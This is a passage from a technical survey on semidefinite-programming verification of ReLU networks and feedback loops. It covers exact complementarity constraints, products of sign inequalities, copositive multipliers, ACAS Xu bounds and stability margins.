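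With more than one layer, the relaxation is usually loose under either definition. Zhang's example is ReLU(ReLU(x)), which equals ReLU(x). For x between −1 and 1, the relaxation of a single ReLU allows an output of up to 0.5 at x = 0. Applying the formula twice raises this limit to 3√3/8 ≈ 0.65, because the first neuron's output is also a random quantity with its own excess square. Adding the bounds 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 on the first neuron lowers the limit only to about 0.60. A verifier would avoid this loss by detecting that the second neuron is always on, but deeper layers of a trained network also contain undecided neurons.

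Zhang's experiments show the same difference between one layer and two. They used 1,000 pairs of digit images, with one image as the clean input and the network's output on the other as the target. For the first layer of a convolutional network, the relaxation was tight in 100% of cases at suitable tolerances. For two or more layers, it was never tight except at tolerances so large that the clean input already met the target.

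Later methods narrow the remaining gap by adding constraints. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) solves a sequence of semidefinite programs, adding cuts at each step to narrow the gap further. Lan, Brueckner and Lomuscio add linear constraints based on eigenvectors and combine them with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and can provably reduce the gap to zero.

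## Why do exact neurons not make the whole proof exact?

The exact constraints allow a neuron only one output for each input, but a semidefinite relaxation imposes them only on average. When two neurons share an input, the averages for one neuron may come from different inputs than the averages for the other. This loses precision even in a network with two neurons.

### A network that returns its input

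Consider the network

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

on the interval from −1 to 1. It differs from the |x| network only in the minus sign, and it returns x itself. ReLU networks can use such a pair to carry a signed number through a layer, since a single ReLU would turn negative values into 0. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two post-activations, and suppose an analyst wants to prove g(x) − x ≤ 0, that is, y₁ − y₂ − x ≤ 0.

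With the exact form for each neuron and x² ≤ 1 for the input, the S-procedure gives

½ − (y₁ − y₂ − x) = ¼(1 − x²) + y₁(x − y₁) + ½y₂ + ½(y₂ + x) + ¼(1 + x − 2y₁)².

No term on the right is negative, so g(x) − x ≤ ½. These constraints cannot prove anything smaller. To see why, let x be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the first neuron work correctly, and let the second neuron always output 0:

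| | x | y₁ | y₂ | y₁ − x | y₂ + x | y₁ − y₂ − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability ½ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

At x = −1 the second neuron should output 1, and the inequality y₂ + x ≥ 0 fails. At x = 1 the left side equals 1, which is enough for the inequality to hold on average. Both equalities hold in each row, and the average error is ½.

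In this example the second neuron acts as the linear gain 0. The exact form rules out that gain when the sign inequalities apply to every input, but here the slack at one input offsets the violation at the other. The gain 1 is allowed for the same reason, because setting y₂ = −x in both rows satisfies all the constraints on average and also gives ½.

Linear programming with the triangle relaxation proves the same bound of ½, so the semidefinite program is no tighter here. The errors also add up. If a layer carries ten independent signed inputs in this way and the next layer sums them, the bound on the sum is too high by 5.

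### Perfect neurons with different inputs

Better constraints on the individual neurons reduce the error but do not remove it. The two extra inequalities per neuron in the previous section made each neuron's lifted matrix an average over correct ReLU pairs inside the interval. On [−1, 1], they require the average of y² to be at most the average of y, and likewise for the negative part.

Suppose both neurons satisfy these inequalities. Let m be the average of x and X the average of x², and let y₁ and y₂ now stand for averages as well. The first neuron satisfies y₁ ≤ (m + √X)/2, as before. For the second neuron, complementarity splits X into the average squares of the positive and negative parts, so X ≤ y₂ + (y₂ + m), which gives y₂ ≥ (X − m)/2. Together,

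y₁ − y₂ − m ≤ (√X − X)/2.

The right side has a maximum of ⅛ at X = ¼, and a lifted matrix attains this value. In that matrix, the first neuron's entries come from x = ½ and x = −½ with equal probability. The second neuron's entries come from x = 1 and x = −1 with probability ⅛ each, and from x = 0 otherwise. Each neuron computes ReLU correctly on its own inputs. The two sets of inputs differ, but both have average 0 and average square ¼, and the matrix contains no other information about x.

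The constraints already describe each neuron exactly, so removing the remaining error takes constraints that involve both neurons at once.

### Multiplying sign inequalities from two neurons

For ReLU, the numbers y₁, y₂, y₁ − x and y₂ + x are all nonnegative, and so is the product of any two of them. Two of these products, y₁y₂ ≥ 0 and (y₁ − x)(y₂ + x) ≥ 0, are enough to prove the true bound, because

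(y₁ − y₂ − x)² = y₁(y₁ − x) + y₂(y₂ + x) − y₁y₂ − (y₁ − x)(y₂ + x).

The first two terms on the right are zero by complementarity, and the last two are at most zero. These statements hold on average in the lifted relaxation, so the average of the square on the left is zero. A square with average zero is zero in every outcome, so g(x) = x throughout.

For the S-procedure, write h = y₁ − y₂ − x. Then for every d > 0,

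d − h = (√d − h/(2√d))² + (1/(4d)) · [y₁y₂ + (y₁ − x)(y₂ + x) − y₁(y₁ − x) − y₂(y₂ + x)],

which proves h ≤ d. The multiplier 1/(4d) grows as the bound tightens, and for d = 0.001 it is 250. No certificate built from these constraints attains d = 0, although the bounds come as close to it as the solver's precision permits.

Both products are necessary, because each rules out a false run that the other allows. The run with y₂ = 0 satisfies y₁y₂ ≥ 0, but it gives (y₁ − x)(y₂ + x) an average of −½. The run with y₂ = −x satisfies (y₁ − x)(y₂ + x) ≥ 0, but it gives y₁y₂ an average of −½. With only one product, the bound therefore stays at ½.

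Earlier semidefinite methods contain neither. In the comparison by Brown and colleagues, the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues has no sign constraints on products of different neurons. The slope constraints of Fazlyab and colleagues include only mixed products, which multiply one neuron's post-activation by another neuron's negative part. Both false runs satisfy the constraints on mixed products, so the best bound either method can prove for this network is ½. Brown and colleagues propose a relaxation that requires every entry of the lifted matrix to be nonnegative, so it includes all the products and gives the true bound.

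### Copositive weights

For n neurons, the post-activations yᵢ and the negative parts wᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ form a vector p of 2n nonnegative numbers. A certificate can use a nonnegatively weighted sum of all products of two entries of p, which gives the constraint pᵀQp ≥ 0 for a matrix Q with no negative entries.

The weights can be more general. Since p has no negative entries, pᵀQp ≥ 0 whenever Q is copositive, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v with no negative entries. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is copositive because its quadratic form is 2v₁v₂, but its eigenvalue of −1 means it is not positive semidefinite. A copositive matrix can also have negative entries. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is copositive because its quadratic form is (v₁ − v₂)².

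*Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* introduced these weights because positive semidefinite matrices cannot express the sign information. If Q is positive semidefinite, pᵀQp ≥ 0 holds for every vector p, whatever the signs of its entries, so the inequality excludes no vectors.

### The complete set of homogeneous constraints

Vahedi Noori and colleagues determined whether products of this kind miss any useful homogeneous quadratic constraints on a layer of n ReLUs. These constraints have the form zᵀMz ≥ 0, with z = (x, y) and no linear or constant terms. The researchers characterised every matrix M for which the constraint is valid.

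The proof handles each on/off pattern separately. With vᵢ = |xᵢ|, a neuron that is on has xᵢ = yᵢ = vᵢ, and one that is off has xᵢ = −vᵢ and yᵢ = 0. Within a pattern, x and y are linear functions of v, and zᵀMz becomes vᵀM_Dv, where D is a diagonal matrix that records the pattern with entries of 1 and −1. Every v without negative entries occurs for some input, so the constraint holds throughout the pattern exactly when M_D is copositive. It holds for all inputs exactly when all 2ⁿ matrices M_D are copositive.

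Two neurons have four on/off patterns. The product y₁y₂ equals v₁v₂ when both neurons are on and 0 otherwise, so y₁y₂ ≥ 0 holds in all four. The product y₁x₂ equals −v₁v₂ when the first neuron is on and the second is off, so y₁x₂ ≥ 0 is not a valid constraint.

The same argument works for constraints with linear and constant terms. Appending a 1 to v turns each condition into copositivity of a matrix with n + 1 rows. Leaky ReLU also has 2ⁿ conditions, because it is a weighted sum of x and ReLU(x). The paper also derives a complete set for constraints on pairs of inputs.

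### ReLU and its mirror image

A homogeneous constraint takes the same value at (x, y) and (−x, −y), so if ReLU satisfies it, the flipped ReLU does too. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that the repeated ReLU and its flipped version are the only functions that satisfy the complete set.

For a fixed vector x, complementarity leaves yᵢ = 0 or yᵢ = xᵢ for each neuron. The product constraints then require all nonzero yᵢ and yᵢ − xᵢ to have the same sign. If that sign is positive, y is the ReLU output, and if it is negative, y is the flipped output, min(x, 0). The constraints therefore admit only these two outputs for each input vector.

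To extend this result to functions, the proof must also rule out functions that use ReLU for some input vectors and flipped ReLU for others. The published proof does this by assuming that each output depends only on its own pre-activation and then comparing two different neurons. If one neuron followed ReLU at some nonzero value and another followed flipped ReLU at some nonzero value, an input vector containing both values would violate one of the products. Without this assumption the theorem fails, because a function that switches between ReLU and flipped ReLU from one input vector to another satisfies every constraint. Assuming continuity instead would also be enough when n is at least 2, because the two outputs coincide only at x = 0, and the input space stays connected without that point.

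The theorem is false for n = 1, where there is no second neuron to compare with. The homogeneous constraints for a single neuron have the form ax² + 2bxy + cy² ≥ 0. The left side equals ax² on the line y = 0 and (a + 2b + c)x² on the line y = x, so the two patterns give the conditions a ≥ 0 and a + 2b + c ≥ 0. Every valid constraint therefore holds on both lines for positive and negative x, so the constraints still allow the gains 0 and 1.

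Two neurons differ from one because of the shape of their regions. A single neuron is on for a half-line of inputs. A quadratic form has the same value at a point and at its reflection through the origin, so a quadratic condition that holds on the half-line holds on the whole line. With two neurons, each on/off pattern occupies a quadrant, and reflection adds only the opposite quadrant. The MaxMin activation, which outputs the larger and the smaller of its two inputs, is similar to the single neuron because its two regions are half-planes, and reflection extends each to the whole plane. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that its complete set of quadratic constraints needs just two conditions, both ordinary positive semidefiniteness.

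Whether the flipped ReLU matters depends on the property being proved. In the identity network, it gives the correct output, min(0, x) − min(0, −x) = x, and the certificate above uses no linear sign inequality. In the |x| network, it gives −|x|, so a proof of f ≥ −0.5 also needs y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x. A certificate whose vector contains the constant 1 can include these inequalities, and including them also removes the one-neuron exception. In a feedback loop without biases, the flipped ReLU reflects every trajectory through the origin, so it does not affect whether the loop returns to rest.

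### Why slope constraints become redundant

Complementarity reduces the slope constraint between neurons i and j to yᵢwⱼ + yⱼwᵢ ≥ 0, as the previous section showed. Both terms are products of sign inequalities, so a certificate that already contains complementarity and these products can reproduce the slope constraint with any weight. Adding the slope constraint separately therefore does not strengthen the certificate.

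Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove this for the family of Zames–Falb constraints on a layer at a single time. Each constraint has a weight matrix whose off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and whose rows and columns have nonnegative sums. The diagonal entries go into the equality multipliers, and the off-diagonal entries, with their signs reversed, become weights on the mixed products yᵢwⱼ. The proof doesn't use the condition on the sums. It is needed for slope-restricted functions for which yᵢwᵢ can be negative, but for ReLU it only restricts the search.

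In *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (2024), Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues note the same inclusion for products with nonnegative weights. They also give a five-neuron loop that the products prove stable but the single-time Zames–Falb constraints do not.

A later paper by Vahedi Noori and colleagues puts the weights for the products in three matrices, one each for yᵢyⱼ, wᵢwⱼ and yᵢwⱼ. All entries of the first two must be nonnegative. In the third, only the off-diagonal entries must be nonnegative, because the diagonal contains the multipliers of the complementarity equations.

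The slope constraints in Fazlyab and colleagues' certificates are not redundant, because there they are the only link between neurons.

### Relaxing copositivity

Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large matrices. The standard relaxation requires the matrix to be a sum S + N, where S is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries. Every such sum is copositive, and a semidefinite program can search for one. For matrices with up to four rows, the relaxation is exact. With five rows, some copositive matrices are not such sums. The usual example is the Horn matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal, −1 between neighbours when the five indices are arranged in a circle, and 1 elsewhere.

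Vahedi Noori and colleagues apply the relaxation to two formulations:

| | Complete set | Products and complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| Copositive matrices | 2ⁿ | 1 |
| Rows in each | n | 2n |
| Relaxation exact up to | 4 neurons | 2 neurons |

In a feedback example with four neurons, the complete set gave the better bounds. The paper concludes that the products and complementarity form a strictly smaller family of constraints. But the two families are the same if copositivity is imposed exactly, so the difference in the example must come from the relaxation of copositivity.

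To see this, write a valid constraint as pᵀKp ≥ 0. The 2ⁿ conditions state that K is copositive on all nonnegative vectors p with yᵢwᵢ = 0 for every i. None of them involves the entry of K that couples yᵢ to wᵢ, and the free multiplier of the complementarity equation can give this entry any value. Let α and β be the diagonal entries of K for yᵢ and wᵢ, and choose √(αβ) for the coupling entry. The part of pᵀKp that involves yᵢ and wᵢ is then

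(√α yᵢ + √β wᵢ)² + terms linear in yᵢ and wᵢ.

If α and β are positive, we can trade yᵢ against wᵢ while keeping the squared term fixed. The form changes linearly as we do this, so it is smallest at an end, where yᵢ or wᵢ is zero. If α is zero, the conditions imply that setting yᵢ to zero cannot increase the form, and if β is zero, the same holds for wᵢ. Repeating this step for each neuron turns any nonnegative p into one with yᵢwᵢ = 0 for all i, without increasing the form. The conditions guarantee that the form is nonnegative for such p, so K is copositive with the chosen entries.

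Products with copositive weights, together with complementarity, therefore contain every valid homogeneous constraint. The 2ⁿ conditions are still useful because they involve smaller matrices, for which the relaxation is tighter. With three or four neurons they are exact, whereas the single large matrix has six or eight rows and its relaxation may not be exact. However, the number of conditions grows to 1,024 for ten neurons and more than a million for twenty.

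In the single-matrix formulation, a verifier can also drop the positive semidefinite part S. A certificate requires the total matrix to have no positive eigenvalue, and removing a positive semidefinite term only makes this easier. That leaves the nonnegative weights in N, which Nishinaka and colleagues use directly. For two neurons, adding other homogeneous constraints to these weights and the complementarity multipliers would not prove anything more.

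### Blocks of neurons in a real network

Four products link each pair of neurons: yᵢyⱼ, wᵢwⱼ, yᵢwⱼ and wᵢyⱼ. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so if all 300 were undecided, there would be 179,400 of these products.

Khalife and colleagues reduce the number of products by dividing the undecided neurons into blocks and using products only within each block. Every neuron also keeps its own exact form, including the linear sign inequalities, and interval bounds on x and y. With blocks of ten, 300 neurons would need 5,400 products, about 3% of the total. Each block's relaxation is the sum S + N, although by the argument above, N alone would give the same bounds with fewer unknowns.

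The choice of blocks determines which links the proof can use. The paper suggests filling them in the order of the neurons, in which case a block may span two layers, or grouping neurons of one layer whose incoming weights point in similar directions. The similarity rule can separate neurons whose products are decisive for the proof. For example, the two neurons of the identity network have weights 1 and −1, which point in opposite directions and so receive the lowest possible similarity. Ranking pairs by the absolute value of the similarity would keep these two together.

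Khalife and colleagues also tighten the neuron bounds used in the certificate. Interval bound propagation treats the neurons of a layer as independent, so it allows combinations of values that the network never produces, and this excess grows with depth. Khalife and colleagues instead bound each layer with a polytope. A semidefinite program finds the polytope's limit in each of several directions, and linear programs then use the polytope to bound the next layer's pre-activations.

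The directions include each neuron's own axis and those that the next weight matrix amplifies most, 25 of them in the experiments. Every direction needs its own semidefinite program, so this step applies the exact form to each neuron separately rather than in blocks. The bounds were on average 39% narrower than those from interval propagation in the fifth hidden layer and 62% narrower in the sixth. Adding directions for pairs of neurons raised the reduction in the deepest layer to between 96% and 98% but required more computation.

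The table shows the average widths of the intervals for the five outputs, with blocks of up to ten neurons.

| Method | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Solver time per bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact form only, interval bounds | 182.2 | 150.0 | 156.3 | 179.5 | 172.2 | 8.3 s |
| With blocks, interval bounds | 128.2 | 107.9 | 110.9 | 126.4 | 120.5 | 239 s |
| With blocks, polytope bounds | 93.1 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 258 s |

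The first two rows differ only in the products that link neurons. Adding these products narrows the intervals by 28% to 30% but takes about 29 times as much solver time. The ten bounds for one network take about 40 minutes. The polytope bounds narrow the intervals by a further 27% to 30%. The last time listed in the table excludes computing the polytopes. This took 0.03 seconds for a single direction in the first layer and 14.2 seconds in the sixth, though the programs within a layer can run in parallel.

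All three versions gave narrower intervals than the other tools in the comparison. With blocks and polytope bounds, the intervals were about a quarter as wide as α-CROWN's. α-CROWN is faster, and its output intervals shrank by about 33% when it used the neuron bounds from the polytopes.

The paper does not give the true output ranges, so the remaining error is unknown. It also does not combine the polytope bounds with the exact form alone. That combination would take less computation and might recover much of the improvement, because better neuron bounds show that more neurons are always on or always off, and the products correct nothing for those neurons.

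The method also proved three standard safety properties for all the ACAS Xu networks to which they apply. One requires the first output to stay at or below 1,500. The other two require that the first output not be the smallest, so the proof must show that at least one of the other four outputs is no larger for every input. Khalife and colleagues subtract the first output from each of the other four and bound a weighted sum of the differences. If the weights are nonnegative and not all zero, and the sum is never positive, then at least one positively weighted difference is zero or negative at each input, though which one may vary. Where the program found no certificate for the whole input set, they split the set and tried again on each part.

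Keeping fewer products and weakening the semidefinite condition also saves computation. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) introduces product variables only for selected pairs of inputs and neurons. Linear inequalities derived from the two variables' intervals limit each product, and a small positive semidefinite condition on two rows and columns replaces the condition on the whole matrix. Solvers handle such conditions as second-order cone constraints, which require less computation. If all methods use the same neuron bounds and linear constraints, the resulting bound is at least as good as the one from linear programming and no better than the one from the full semidefinite program.

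## How much does the exact form gain in feedback loops?

In a feedback loop, a network's output affects its next input, so an error in the description of one neuron can grow at every step. Analysts usually want to know whether the loop always returns to rest.

The standard model is a linear system with ReLU in its feedback path. Its state s is a list of numbers that changes from one time step to the next by

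s⁺ = As + By, x = Cs + Dy, y = ReLU(x),

where s⁺ is the next state and A, B, C and D are fixed matrices. Recurrent networks without biases have this form, and so does a linear machine under a ReLU controller. The loop is stable if s tends to zero from every starting state.

A Lyapunov proof looks for an energy-like quantity V(s) = sᵀPs, with P positive semidefinite, that falls at every step. The S-procedure supplies the condition

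V(s⁺) − V(s) + (weighted constraints) ≤ −ε‖s‖²

for some ε > 0. The weighted constraints are nonnegative on every run of the loop, so V falls by at least ε‖s‖² per step. Since V never drops below zero, the sum of all the ‖s‖² is finite, and s tends to zero. If the sector condition is the only constraint, this test is the classical circle criterion.

### A loop with one neuron

Consider the loop

s⁺ = −2s + 2.1 ReLU(s).

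A positive state shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step. A negative state doubles in size and turns positive, then shrinks in the same way. Starting from −1, the state goes to 2, 0.2, 0.02 and so on, so the loop is stable.

If a gain of 0 replaces ReLU, the loop becomes s⁺ = −2s and diverges. It also diverges for every other gain below about 0.476. By the linear-gain argument, sector and slope constraints therefore cannot prove that the ReLU loop is stable.

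A one-step proof fails even with an exact description of ReLU, because V = ps² quadruples when the state s goes from −1 to 2. But after two steps, the state s⁺⁺ is always at most a fifth the size of s, so the claim to prove is (s⁺⁺)² ≤ 0.04s².

Let a = ReLU(s), b = a − s and d = ReLU(s⁺) − s⁺. All three are nonnegative, and the loop's equations become

s = a − b, s⁺ = 0.1a + 2b, s⁺⁺ = 0.01a + 0.2b + 2.1d.

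Complementarity gives ab = 0 at the first step and d(0.1a + 2b + d) = 0 at the second. Using the second equation to replace d², we get

0.04s² − (s⁺⁺)² = 0.0399a² + 0.399ad + 7.98bd.

The right side is nonnegative because ad ≥ 0 and bd ≥ 0, which proves the claim.

The product bd excludes the gain 0. With that gain, b = −s and d = 2s, so bd = −2s², which is negative. The product ad is zero, so it cannot exclude the gain on its own. The proof does not need ad, because the right side also equals 0.0399(a + 10d)² + 15.96bd.

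### Why the sign inequalities enter as products

In the certificates for feedforward networks, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x each had its own multiplier. If we try this in the one-neuron loop, with the vector (a, b, 1) and the extra terms ηa + νb, the matrix inequality has a row for the constant 1. The diagonal entry of that row is zero because neither V nor the complementarity equation has a constant term.

If a symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalues, any row with a zero on the diagonal must be entirely zero. Otherwise the matrix would contain a block with rows (p, q) and (q, 0), where q ≠ 0. The block's determinant, −q², is negative, so the block would have a positive eigenvalue, and so would the matrix. The constant's row has a zero on the diagonal and its other entries are η/2 and ν/2, so the multipliers η and ν must both be zero.

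A scaling argument leads to the same conclusion. If we halve the state, V(s⁺) − V(s) shrinks to a quarter of its value, but ηa shrinks only to half. Close enough to the origin, the linear term is therefore too large for the quadratic terms to offset.

Restricting the proof to a bounded region does not help. The constraint R² − ‖s‖² ≥ 0, with multiplier γ, adds γR² to the diagonal entry for the constant term. That entry cannot be positive, so γ must be zero.

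Products such as ad and bd avoid the problem because they scale in the same way as V. ReLU satisfies ReLU(tx) = t ReLU(x) for every t ≥ 0, so multiplying a whole run of the loop by t gives another run. Nishinaka and colleagues use this to prove that if such a loop is stable near the origin, it is stable from every starting state.

In their 2024 work on recurrent networks, Vahedi Noori and colleagues examined whether this scaling property yields further constraints by rescaling each neuron by its own nonnegative factor. Rescaling adds nothing to the family built from products and complementarity, because its nonnegative weights stay nonnegative, but it does enlarge the family of slope constraints, because the rescaled weights can violate the original condition on their row and column sums. Linear gains scale the same way as ReLU, so they also satisfy the enlarged family, and the limit they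 set remains.

### Strengthening the classical tests

Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2023), in *Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems*, derived constraints tailored to ReLU and used them to strengthen two classical tests for continuous-time loops, the circle criterion and the Popov criterion. The Popov criterion adds to V the integral of the activation function from 0 to x. For ReLU this integral is ½y², so V can be a different quadratic for each on/off pattern.

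The strengthened tests are still matrix inequalities, but they place weaker restrictions on the unknown matrices. Richardson, Turner and colleagues (2024) did the same for discrete-time loops in *Strengthened stability analysis of discrete-time Lurie systems involving ReLU neural networks*. In both cases, the numerical examples showed a favourable balance between precision and complexity.

With a single neuron and a single step, however, products cannot improve on the circle criterion. The only products available are y², (y − x)² and y(y − x). The first two are squares, so they are nonnegative for any x and y and exclude nothing. The third is zero by complementarity, so its multiplier λ may have either sign. But the constraint term −2λy² has to outweigh the nonnegative term BᵀPB·y² in V(s⁺). If x does not depend on y at the same instant (D = 0), λ must therefore be positive whenever BᵀPB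 is, and the sector condition already allows any λ ≥ 0.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtain more products by lifting the loop, which means treating N consecutive steps as one large step. The state stays the same size, but the lifted loop has N copies of each neuron, and products can link any two of them. V then has to fall only from the start of each N-step window to its end. The two-step proof above uses this method with N = 2.

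### The stability margin of a standard loop

Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark from earlier work on slope-restricted functions. It is a Lur'e system with one nonlinearity. Written as a recursion, it is

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − α(2y(t) + 0.92y(t−1)),

where α ≥ 0 scales the feedback. The stability margin is the largest α up to which a test proves the loop stable.

Slope-based tests cannot prove stability for α above about 1.087, because they must also cover the linear case y = x. In that case, the recursion becomes x(t+1) = (0.5 − 2α)x(t) − 0.92αx(t−1), and the roots of its characteristic equation have the product 0.92α. When α exceeds 1/0.92 ≈ 1.087, at least one root is larger than 1 in absolute value, so some solutions grow without limit.

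The ReLU loop, by contrast, is stable for every α, with x always tending to zero. After the first step, y(t−1) is never negative, so if x(t) is negative, x(t+1) is too. Once x has been negative for two steps, all the feedback terms are zero and x halves at each step. If x(t) is positive, x(t+1) is at most half of x(t), and for α above 0.25 it is negative.

The table shows how much of this the proofs recover. The values for three and four steps come from the 2025 paper by Vahedi Noori and colleagues, which used the same loop, and the others come from their 2024 paper.

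| Steps N | Slope constraints | ReLU constraints | Limit for any quadratic V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | – |
| 2 | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 0.651 |
| 3 | 0.8072 | 1.1734 | 1.172 |
| 4 | 0.8484 | 2.2156 | 2.214 |
| 5 | 0.8636 | 4.2999 | 4.297 |
| 8 | 0.8820 | 33.472 | 33.46 |
| 12 | 0.8911 | 181.543 | 533.5 |

Over one step, both tests reduce to the circle criterion. Over five steps, the ReLU constraints already prove stability at four times a value that is an upper limit for every slope-based test. As a check, Vahedi Noori and colleagues simulated the ReLU loop at α = 100 from 20 random starting states, and every run returned to zero.

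The last column follows from a single run of the true loop. Start with x = 1 and no earlier output. For α above 0.25, the next value is 0.5 − 2α, which is negative, and the one after that is 0.25 − 1.92α. From then on the feedback is zero and x halves at each step, so after N steps it equals

−(1.92α − 0.25)/2ᴺ⁻².

For N ≥ 2, this final state is a negative multiple c of the starting state. Since V is quadratic, V(cs) = c²V(s) for any state s, so V falls over N steps only if |c| < 1. That requires α < (2ᴺ⁻² + 0.25)/1.92, however precisely we describe ReLU.

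For horizons from two to eight steps, the margins found with ReLU constraints match this limit to within the tolerance of the search. The products therefore lose nothing measurable on this loop, and the margin is finite because of the form of the Lyapunov function. It also follows from the formula that two steps bring no improvement and that each further step roughly doubles the margin. At twelve steps the limit is 533.5, but the search covered only values up to 200. The reported margin of 181.5 is below even 200, which suggests numerical difficulty rather than a weakness in the constraints.

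### Could better slope constraints close the gap?

The slope column understates what slope constraints can do. Earlier work with Zames–Falb multipliers reached 1.087 on this loop, the highest value possible for the whole class of functions. The fair comparison for the 181.5 at twelve steps is therefore 1.087 rather than 0.8911.

The known slope constraints are the largest valid family only among constraints built from products of y with x − y. Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, also allowed products of y with y and of x − y with x − y, taken at different times. This larger family is stronger. ChatGPT 5.5 supplied a small example of a constraint that holds for every pair of sequences with the required ordering but that no Zames–Falb multiplier can reproduce, even with squares added.

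Kharitenko then applied the larger family to a different loop, with a single nonlinearity whose slopes lie between 0 and κ. Zames–Falb multipliers prove this loop stable only up to κ ≈ 1.84, and from κ = 2.1471 on, it is known to be unstable for some function in the class. The new test proves stability up to κ = 2.1466, which closes almost the whole gap. This answers the question Khong and Su left open, because at κ = 2 the loop is stable for every function in the class, but no Zames–Falb multiplier proves it.

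On the benchmark, the new constraints cannot prove stability beyond 1.087 either, because the linear gain satisfies them too.

### Constraints with a memory

Lifting cuts time into windows, and its products combine only values from the same window. Vahedi Noori and colleagues (2025) replaced the windows with a running memory of recent inputs and outputs. These dynamic constraints include the Zames–Falb constraints as a special case and, like them, use the same weights at every time. V can depend on the stored values as well as on the state, so the limit in the table no longer applies.

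On the same benchmark, the margins at horizons of one to four were 0.6504, 1.4553, 169.68 and 221.19. At a horizon of three, lifting with ReLU constraints had reached only 1.1734. The corresponding dynamic test for slope-restricted functions reached only 0.9109, although longer filters raised this to the 1.087 given earlier.

### Bounding the response to disturbances

A stable loop can still amplify disturbances, and its ℓ₂ gain measures the worst amplification. The gain is the smallest γ for which, when the loop starts at rest, the output e satisfies ‖e‖ ≤ γ‖d‖ for every disturbance d with finite norm. The norm is the square root of the sum of squares over all times. To bound the gain, one adds |e(k)|² − γ²|d(k)|² to the left side of the Lyapunov inequality at each time step k and looks for the smallest γ for which a certificate still exists.

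Vahedi Noori and colleagues (2024) tested a system with four state variables and two neurons. Over one step, ReLU constraints gave a gain bound of 7.556, compared with 34.379 from slope constraints. The exact form helps even over one step because two neurons already have products between them. Over six steps, the bounds were 3.128 and 4.263, so the ratio between them fell from about 4.5 to 1.4. The true gain of this loop is unknown, and both bounds may still be above it.

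In 2026, Vahedi Noori and colleagues extended the dynamic constraints from one neuron to a whole layer and tested them on another loop with two neurons. The table shows the gain bound they found for each number of past steps included in the constraints.

| Constraints | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, dynamic | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, lifted | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
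| Slope, dynamic | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Slope, lifted | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

The best upper bound on the gain, 1.136, is close to the true value. The output in this example is the first neuron's post-activation, and a single unit pulse can enter that neuron's pre-activation directly. The neuron then outputs 1, after which both pre-activations are negative and the output stays at zero. The true gain is therefore at least 1.

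How the constraints link different times matters here as much as how they describe ReLU. Dynamic slope constraints with one past step give a bound of 1.787, better than the 2.357 that lifted ReLU constraints reach with three. But the slope bound stops improving at 1.698, while the ReLU bound keeps falling. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also prove that, in theory, a longer memory never makes the dynamic bound worse, because the extra weights can be set to zero.

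### What the complete set adds

The experiments so far used products with nonnegative weights. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also tested the complete set of homogeneous constraints, on a loop with four state variables and four neurons. A factor α scales the neurons' effect on the loop, so at α = 0 only the linear part remains, with a gain of 39.8.

With products, complementarity and the usual relaxation of copositivity, the semidefinite program found no certificate for α of 0.699 or more. With the complete set, it proved stability up to about 1.10 and also gave smaller gain bounds at lower values of α. The difference between the two limits measures how much the relaxation loses on the larger matrix.

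The relaxation of the complete set is exact for four neurons, so, up to solver precision, no homogeneous quadratic constraint combined with a quadratic V over this step can prove stability beyond 1.10. The loop may be stable beyond that value, but proving it would require a longer horizon or a different kind of Lyapunov function.

### Proving that a ReLU loop is unstable

A stability test can fail because the loop is unstable or because the test is too weak to prove it stable. Nishinaka and colleagues use the exact form to determine which is true for some continuous-time loops, where the state changes at the rate As + By.

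They look for a state h from which the loop moves straight outwards or stays where it is. Such a state satisfies

Ah + Bg = λh, with λ ≥ 0 and g = ReLU(Ch + Dg).

Because ReLU preserves positive scaling, the trajectory that starts at h is then e^(λt)h, which never returns to zero. Writing the condition on g in the exact form and replacing the products of h and g with a lifted matrix gives a semidefinite program, which is the dual of the stability test and so has a solution whenever that test fails.

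If the solution has rank one, it gives h directly and proves that the loop is unstable. Unlike in the dual test of Gyotoku and colleagues, the run belongs to the ReLU loop itself, because ReLU is the only function that satisfies the exact form once the solution has the correct sign.

In one example with two state variables and five neurons, the method found a trajectory that starts at h = (−0.628, −0.778) and grows at the rate λ = 0.104. The same loop returns to rest when started from (1, 1), so a few simulations could easily miss the instability.

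When the rank is higher than one, Nishinaka and colleagues add matrix variables that stand for products with powers of λ, which gives a hierarchy of increasingly strict programs. In another five-neuron example, the first two levels were inconclusive, but the third gave a rank-one solution with λ = 0.486. They have not proved that the hierarchy always finds a state from which the loop moves straight outwards when one exists. The search also cannot detect instability in a loop that diverges while oscillating and has no such state.

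## What does the exact form cost, and when is the sector enough?

The exact form adds two multipliers per neuron to the one that the sector condition uses. The products that link neurons add far more:

| Constraints | Multipliers for n neurons | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | n | 100 | 1,000 |
| Exact form | 3n | 300 | 3,000 |
| Exact form and slope links | 3n + n(n − 1)/2 | 5,250 | 502,500 |
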